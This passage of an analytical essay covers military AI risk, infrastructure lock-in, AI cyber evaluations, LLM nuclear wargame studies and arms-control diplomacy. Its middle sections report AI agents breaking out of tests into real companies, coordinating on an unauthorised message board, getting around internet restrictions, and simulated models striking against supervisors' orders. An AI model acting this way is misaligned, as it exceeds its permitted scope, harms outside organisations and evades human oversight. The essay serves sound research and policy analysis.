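How hard these models are to switch off depends on what they do. If a maintenance model fails, engineers can go back to servicing the generator on a fixed schedule, but if a model that adjusts the equipment directly fails, something else has to take over immediately. CISA advises caution with such models because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

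A company can acquire AI unintentionally, because some devices now come with it built in, and the AI may need an internet connection to work. CISA therefore advises buyers to agree with suppliers on when buyers can disable AI features, and to keep that control themselves. A waterworks that didn't do this might need its supplier's permission to switch off part of its plant.

CISA's examples mix established uses with potential ones, so they don't show how common these uses are. *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* (2025) describes AI use in infrastructure control as being in its early days. A model that predicts when a generator will break down isn't military AI, even if the generator supplies an army base.

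### Intruders who arrive before the war

States have been hacking one another's infrastructure for years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon indicated that Beijing was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, which could keep the United States and its allies from interfering with an invasion of Taiwan. The Security Boulevard article *CISA's 'CI Fortify' Aims to Secure Critical Infrastructure During Conflicts* (2026) reports that in April 2026, during the war with Iran, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that Iranian-backed groups were targeting American infrastructure. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict attackers "will have some access" to their control networks.

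The governments making these attributions are rivals of the accused, and outsiders can't check all the evidence. But the agencies are also telling companies to spend money on the problem, which suggests they take it seriously. The warnings are about access and would be just as worrying without AI.

AI could make such an intrusion harder to end. A state might leave behind a program that chose its own targets after losing contact with its owners. The owners might be unable to stop it, even after a ceasefire, and the victim might not know where to look for it. Military AI would then be literally embedded in infrastructure, but the official warnings don't describe anything like this.

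### Could automated defence become indispensable?

Intruders give operators a reason to automate their defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has written with the National Cyber Security Centre that AI can scan systems at machine speed, find weaknesses and map complicated attack routes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

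In 2026, AISI used AI models to look for security problems in its own research platform, and every model found some worth fixing. One basic commercial alarm system failed to flag any of the models' activity as a security event, so an organisation that relied on that alarm alone might not notice an AI attacker.

These uses help people find weaknesses. A program that repelled attacks by itself would be harder to give up, because an engineer can open a valve by hand but can't inspect thousands of network connections a second. How much an operator would need such a program depends on how good AI attackers become.

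AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before its skill with industrial equipment could be tested.

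A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind on these simulations, so this ability may not stay with a few companies for long.

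Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The upward trend is clearer, since two years before the April test the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. The attacker starts with access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. Suppose real defenders had a 10% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps. An attacker able to complete every step would then get through undetected only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If the defenders had only a 1% chance at each step, it would get through about 72% of the time. AISI's results are therefore better evidence of the danger to neglected networks than to well-guarded ones.

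In May AISI said it was adding active defences to its simulations, but its blog posts up to late October included no results from a defended network. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it could put real systems at meaningful risk, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities it observed fell short of successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Many real networks are not fully hardened, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

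If AI attackers keep improving, operators may come to need automated defence all the time. If that defence failed, they could still disconnect the equipment from outside networks.

### How a machine could become too costly to switch off

Lock-in could begin with people forgetting how to work without the AI. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they would need during a failure, but it doesn't report this happening at a particular plant. Better evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as medicine, where doctors became worse at bowel examinations after using AI continuously.

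Meanwhile, other systems come to depend on the machine. The Amazon outage is a documented case of dependence on automation, although customers depended on data centres in general rather than on AI. Damage to a few buildings disrupted payments and food deliveries, and most people ordering a meal had no reason to know that their order passed through one of those buildings.

Operators can miss such dependencies too. *CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on disconnecting vital systems, lists services that industrial equipment may share with office networks, including login systems, clocks and backups. A power company could cut the connection to its head office and find that its engineers can no longer log in. AI adds another component that may have undocumented connections to the rest.

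As more systems depend on the AI and fewer people can replace it, switching it off costs more each year. Suppose an operator suspects a fault and could shut the AI down for a day to check. The shutdown costs $1 million in the first year and 30% more each year after that. If there is a 1% chance that the fault is real and would cause $500 million of damage, the check is worth $5 million. After six years of growth, a shutdown costs $4.8 million, so the operator still checks. After seven, it costs $6.3 million, so the operator leaves the AI running even though the evidence of a fault is the same.

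Shutting down the AI for a check could become too risky sooner if the operator has a hostile rival. If a day without the AI would give the rival an opening that added $10 million to the expected damage, the operator wouldn't do the check even in the first year. Competition could therefore keep the AI running even while the staff still remembered how to do its job.

These invented figures are biased towards lock-in, because they keep the possible damage constant while the cost of a shutdown grows. In reality, an AI that controls more equipment can also do more harm. If the possible damage also grew by 30% a year, the check would always be worth its cost in peacetime. Lock-in happens only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the danger of carrying on, or if people underestimate that danger.

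A crisis could make operators either less or more willing to switch off a military AI. A pause might help the enemy, but a crisis is also when operators have the most reason to suspect that the enemy has tampered with the AI.

### Planning to work by hand

Official advice for a crisis is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from lock-in. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure operators to keep working when cut off from outside networks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance, written with CISA and other agencies, on how to do this.

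An operator starts by identifying the smallest set of systems that can keep its service going. It works out how much power or water its most important customers need, including military sites, and then prepares to disconnect in stages. In the guidance's example, an invented electricity company takes these steps as the threat gets worse:

1. It stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
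2. It stops staff on its own premises from connecting to them remotely.
3. It cuts the links between the control systems and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

Disconnecting a plant in an isolation drill interrupts communication between machines, so people have to do some of the work by hand. The operator would also lose access to any AI model in a distant data centre. But a model on the plant's own computers could keep running throughout. The drill would then not test whether staff could do without the model, so operators would have to switch it off in a separate test.

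CISA advises infrastructure operators to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they do. It also advises them to test AI away from live equipment, and to send data out to it rather than give it standing access to the control network. Many plants have old equipment that doesn't work easily with AI, and AI may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. Both problems should slow adoption and give engineers time to keep a fallback in place.

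Manual fallback has worked after a serious attack. When Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls, which they knew how to use.

Armed forces also practise for this. In NATO's Locked Shields exercise, teams have to keep power equipment running while an attacker is already inside the system. The SANS Institute says the environment it built for the exercise contains nearly 70 pieces of real industrial control equipment. Almost all the participants are military, and most don't work with such equipment in their regular jobs.

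Operators don't have to follow the official advice in CI Fortify, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), although the law firm expects it to influence regulators, insurers and courts. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, says in an article on longform.social that operators haven't made the investment needed to carry it out. He sells products for this purpose, so he has an interest in saying so, but the Australian Signals Directorate also says that building the capability will take time and money.

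Some operators may be unable to isolate every site, particularly if their core work depends on the internet or their sites are far apart. In a crisis, many would also compete for the same fuel, repair companies and incident responders. The plan also assumes that people can still do the work manually, a skill CISA thinks they may lose by relying on AI.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them can miss dependencies. A similar test, such as running a plant for a week with the AI switched off, would be the most direct evidence of whether the operator can manage without it. An operator that keeps postponing the test because the disruption would be too great is already partly locked in.

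## Do AI systems escalate or exceed their orders?

Military AI that nobody can switch off is dangerous mainly if it fails. Evidence about how today's models might fail comes from experiments and real incidents. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries during nuclear crises, and in 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of tests and into real computer systems.

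The evidence covers different kinds of failure. A model that launches missiles after being told to win is following its orders, however disastrous the result, whereas an agent that breaks into a company it was not supposed to attack has exceeded them. Clearer instructions might prevent the missile launch, but they would help less with an agent that doesn't follow its instructions.

### The King's College games

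Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports the King's College London simulations that made headlines in February. He had three language models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader known for unpredictable gestures.

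On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a menu of 30 options:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to the positions held before the crisis
- eleven steps without nuclear weapons, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war
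- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital

Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1000, which the models couldn't see. The first option on this scale that involved using a nuclear weapon, a strike on a military target, was numbered 450. King's College London announced that 95% of the games "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning nuclear weapons were used on the battlefield. Most coverage repeated this figure, which annoyed writers such as Singer, who thinks no government will ever let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

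### What the 95% counts

The figure is the share of games in which either side made a move numbered 450 or higher, which works out to 20 of the 21 games. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went beyond saying it was considering nuclear weapons.

The average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides, which gave the players many chances to make such a move. If a player had a 9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each move, somebody would use one in about 95% of games (1 − 0.91³¹). This estimate is rough because real moves depend on earlier ones, but it fits the data. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at this level in at most 11% of its moves.

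The category also includes two options, numbered 850 and 950, in which a country threatens to destroy its enemy's cities but doesn't fire anything. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use one, the share of games with actual use would be 17 of 21, or 81%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75%. In another passage, Payne says both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and describes tactical use as "less common". The exact share is uncertain, but even the lowest of these figures is high.

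The models differed in how far they went. These are the shares of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| | Used a nuclear weapon or threatened cities (450 or higher) | Threatened cities or went further (850 or higher) | Full nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini's 7% represents one game, the only one in which a model deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games. The model chose a final warning in one and a series of strikes on military targets in the other, but a simulated accident then turned each choice into full nuclear war.

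Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, even a signal, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. An objection in the forum critique is that accidents never made a move less severe, although a real order can also fail to reach the people who would carry it out. There were 46 accidents, or about one for every 14 moves, and Payne's totals include their results. The objection is a good one against blaming GPT-5.2 for two nuclear wars, but an accident could cause a nuclear war only because the model had already escalated to within three steps of it.

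### Rules that reward escalation

The simulation also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. A model could also win by destroying the enemy's capital, provided the enemy didn't destroy its capital on the same turn.

In roughly 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". However, a concession in this game usually only gave territory away, and a compromise that left both sides safer earned no points, so a player trying to win had little reason to look for one. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended with such a compromise, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles and the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

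The descriptions of the crises also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the model was told that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Gemini chose full nuclear war in this scenario, on the fourth turn. In the same scenario, Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by pulling its forces back.

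Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost to both rivals every time, and it reached level 450 in only one game out of six. In the eight games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six. Near the end of one of them, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them much more frightening, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline made the difference.

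Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser. Payne suspects that its caution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people approve of. He thinks this training may raise a model's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out, but he can't prove it without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

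### Earlier games and later ones

In the first widely discussed experiment of this kind, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five much older models. In each simulation, eight copies of a model ran eight countries for 14 imaginary days and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). Some simulations began calmly, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

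All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A version of GPT-4 with no training from human feedback escalated most. This fits Payne's suspicion that such training holds models back, but no army would be likely to use that version.

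Neither study included human players, so they can't show that machines are more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was described. The models' behaviour also changed little when the researchers gave the players different characters. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models.

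*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, had different results. It compared six models with human results in four simulations based on real crises. At first the models chose much as people had, but they diverged in later rounds. Their explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation, with very little reasoning about how to beat an opponent. This is nearly the opposite of the scheming Payne describes, in which Claude was honest about small moves and then went well beyond what it had announced once the stakes rose.

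*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study and the strongest contrary evidence. It gave eight models 76 crises written by specialists in international relations, varied which country the model was advising and how the crisis was described, and asked every question five times. The model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

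Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between fewer than 2% here and 95% in Payne's study arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Gemini 3.1 Pro used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of its answers, the highest rate of any model in the large study. At that rate, a game of 31 moves would include at least one nuclear strike about 45% of the time. That is only about half of 95%, so something other than the counting must explain the rest. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision in each crisis, with no opponent to beat and no score.

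### Where the escalation comes from

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on games run by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI played both sides in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

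League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they discuss, blame the text that models learn from, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson played only a few games and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. They estimate that a few hundred games with a single model would separate the effect of the objectives from the effect of choosing from a menu of options.

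The answer matters to an army because objectives are easier to change than training data. But if League and Dawson are right, that is only partly reassuring, because governments go into crises with objectives, and "settle this on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one. A human adviser would understand that it doesn't mean "whatever the consequences", and an army would have to make sure that a model's output reflected this too.

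### What such games can't show

A missile launched in a simulation kills nobody, and a model may treat the exercise as a story that naturally ends with the launch. League and Dawson note that wargames also give human players a strong bias towards action, because doing nothing makes the game dull. There is little history to check the results against, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between nuclear powers. Payne suggests that this may be partly due to luck.

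The models also played a role that no state has given them. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, although he added that armies already use such models to support decisions. The closest real equivalent to his simulated leaders is a model that advises a person. That person might reject its recommendation or accept it too readily, as many participants did in the experiments on automation bias. None of these games included a human leader who could do either.

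Small changes to a prompt can change how aggressive a model's advice is. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies, and the models often mentioned China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier study of 400 foreign-policy scenarios in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two studies measured different kinds of aggression, so generalizing from either one alone would be misleading. In another experiment, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

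A model's answer can change when it is asked the same question again. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model was the least consistent and one of the two that chose nuclear options most often. But Gemini, the most consistent, was also the most likely to use nuclear weapons.

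This inconsistency is probably the best evidence of failure from the simulations, because it doesn't depend on whether a model treated the game as a real crisis or on what the right answer was. An officer who asks a model once during a crisis can't tell that a second attempt might have produced a very different answer. Asking several times would easily reveal the problem, if there were time and somebody thought to do it.

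The games provide much less evidence about disobedience, because the models were in command and had no superior to disobey. An exception is a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which tested 12 models in simulations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer. This is closer to the feared failure, but it was also simulated.

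### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 an AI system exceeded its limits in the real world. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

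METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August. The test involved about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that when the agents attacked a real company, they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

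Anthropic had the same problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest of these incidents was in April. Reuters reported that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

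These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents exceed their limits. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured this in a simulation. It tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack nobody asked for on targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

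The institute's figures count only attacks that the models *completed*, so they don't establish that newer models are more inclined to exceed their orders. A weaker model might attempt just as many attacks and fail at more of them, in which case the increase would reflect better hacking rather than worse behaviour. The difference hardly matters to the owner of the target, but it matters a lot for predicting what the next model will do, because training might correct a bad inclination, while nobody is likely to make the models worse at hacking on purpose. The figures also don't apply to the version of Astra that customers use, which has its safeguards switched on.

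### Exceeding a task and seeking power

None of these incidents was a military deployment, and nothing published about them indicates that an agent was trying to gain power or avoid being switched off. The people running the tests had asked the agents to hack, but the limit on whom they could hack failed. In Anthropic's case, the people who set up the tests were partly to blame. People who think human error and ordinary software faults are the more likely danger can reasonably cite these incidents as examples.

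The incidents also support part of Rendall and colleagues' case for fearing misaligned AI, since the agents in July did harm in pursuit of a narrow goal when they broke into a company, apparently to learn about a scoring program. But the case also depends on an AI having lasting goals and plans for its own survival. The incidents provide no evidence of either, and the agents' goal was tied to a test that would soon be over.

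The agents' cooperation is harder to dismiss, because developers isolate agents partly to keep one agent's mistake from spreading, and here hundreds made the same mistake together. An army that used several AI systems to check each other would rely on a similar separation. However, about 500 of the agents didn't join the attack, so agents that can read the same messages in the same test don't all act alike.

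Among military uses of AI, cyber operations most resemble these incidents. An army that sends an agent into an enemy's network gives it much the same task as OpenAI did, and the agent might go on to enter computers belonging to a hospital or a neutral country. The evidence applies less well to drones, which typically run much simpler software and have fewer ways around a restriction.

### Are such failures found and corrected?

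The main reply to anyone alarmed by these failures is that people found them. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents within about a week after it ended, let outside investigators examine it, and paused some of its training. Anthropic publicly disclosed its own incidents. Tests are meant to find faults before anyone depends on a system, and a developer that has seen its agents talk to each other can build a better barrier. On this view, the failures of 2026 were embarrassing but part of ordinary engineering, and finding them then was much safer than finding them once an army was using the agents.

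Events since July are a reason to doubt that correction is keeping up. On 20 September, two months after OpenAI identified the culprits, an agent in one of its training runs got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The barrier had still failed, although this was far less serious than an attack on a company and so could be a sign that the barriers were improving.

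OpenAI did not know whose agents were responsible until seven days after the attack had ended. That delay did limited harm when the victim was a company that could repair its systems and go to the press. If an army's agents mistakenly attacked a rival's early-warning network, the rival would have to decide how to respond long before any investigation was finished.

Even if the army found the mistake at once, its opponent might not believe its explanation. In Payne's games, a player could tell its opponent that an action was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action and could not check the claim. Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare records because neither regarded the other as an enemy, but a state that had just suffered a cyberattack would have only its attacker's word that the agents had exceeded their orders.

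## Can states agree to hold back, and check that others do?

Rivals can avoid the default path if they can agree on limits and keep to them. They could limit what a weapon may attack without a person's approval, or how quickly companies and states build the most capable AI. Either agreement on its own would leave much of the danger in place. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and a pause at the biggest AI companies wouldn't affect a drone whose targeting program runs on a cheap chip.

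### Two more years in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In August 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged these states to move towards binding rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes their warning that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway".

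The treaty's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines that no human controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

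The delegates spent the last night arguing over a handful of words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

Accounts differ on who was most responsible. Reuters says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The campaigners in the Los Angeles Times report blame both Russia and the United States for keeping out stronger language, but accuse mainly Russia of obstruction. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.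 The accounts disagree mostly about tactics, since all of them are consistent with neither country wanting a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not want one either and preferred a political commitment without the force of law, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which also relies on the Guardian.

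Under the mandate the conference adopted, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that they are to recommend its legal form in 2028. States haven't promised to adopt the instrument, make it binding, or give up any weapon in the meantime. A single country could also block a binding treaty in 2028, as one could in November.

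Anews reports that the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross committee said states had missed an opportunity. The previous Review Conference, in December 2021, also ended with an agreement to keep talking, according to Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'*. This time the experts at least have a text to work from and a deadline for saying what it should become.

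### What the experts had agreed

They will work from a text they adopted by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair described it a week later at a preparatory meeting, in remarks recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines the weapons and requires human judgment and control so that attacks comply with the laws of war. It also lists ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life and covers who is responsible when something goes wrong.

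The experts reached consensus partly by leaving things out. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. RBC-Ukraine says American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. If that is right, the text lost the safeguard that would matter most for a program like Lavender. Before the final changes, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called an August draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations.

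The requirement of human control is also weaker than it appears. Russia accepted the principle but told the meeting that each state should decide what form control takes. Under that approach, one army could require an officer to approve every target, while another could require only that an officer switch the weapon on. Russia also said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

China said it supported further development of rules, and RBC-Ukraine lists it among the countries that supported a new treaty or were ready to. But the effect of a treaty would depend heavily on how it defined the banned weapons. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which few generals would want anyway. To count as unacceptable, a weapon had to have several features at once, including that nobody could stop it once it had started.

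### Could the others go ahead without the great powers?

In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In December 2024 the full Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the United States was not among the three (Human Rights Watch, 2025). That resolution only set up a meeting, so some of the change may be due to what countries were voting on.

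These votes are not binding, but supporters of a treaty could negotiate one in the Assembly, where no country has a veto, or hold talks of their own. Separate talks have produced a treaty before. After the members of the weapons convention failed to agree on cluster bombs in 2006, Norway began separate talks in February 2007, and countries adopted a ban 15 months later. More than 100 countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster bombs in their war.

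A ban can affect countries that reject it by making a weapon embarrassing to use or hard to sell. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016 and partly blamed the political climate. But this pressure only weakly restrains competition, because a treaty among Austria, Brazil and New Zealand wouldn't reassure an American general about China.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

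The clearest promise between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise doesn't cover the software that warns of an attack or advises the president, where most of the danger from automation bias lies.

A 2025 General Assembly resolution went further and demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine. The three Western countries had already said in 2022 that people would stay in control of decisions about nuclear use, so voting against the resolution doesn't mean a country intends to let AI launch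 missiles. The four may just have been unwilling to let a majority of countries without nuclear weapons set the terms. The United States and Russia also opposed a milder resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

Donald Trump and Xi have since begun a dialogue on AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports Trump saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country was at least a year ahead and that he wasn't "looking to open it up". Trump treated the lead as a reason to keep going, whereas supporters of racing argue that a large lead gives a country room to be careful.

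On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and then that both governments thought a person should be involved in launching any "major military operation".

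A drone that finds and attacks a tank without approval would break the first version, but it would comply with the second if a person had launched the operation, even if machines then chose every target. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation.

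Still, two rivals have now said publicly that people should make some decisions, which is more than they had said before about conventional war. RBC-Ukraine reports that in Geneva that same week, the American delegation mentioned the discussions between Trump and Xi but declined to support a binding treaty.

### Slowing the companies

None of these promises limits how capable AI may become. The heads of AI companies have come closest to proposing such a limit and acting on it.

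In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that AI companies did not need to slow down together.

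On-site evaluators could tell the public whether a company that claims to have paused really has. Their presence alone wouldn't slow development, but competitors would want this information before they paused too. Agreeing to pause together is harder, because rivals that agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law and would probably need a government's permission.

A change in Anthropic's rules shows how strong the pressure to compete is. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it wouldn't pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

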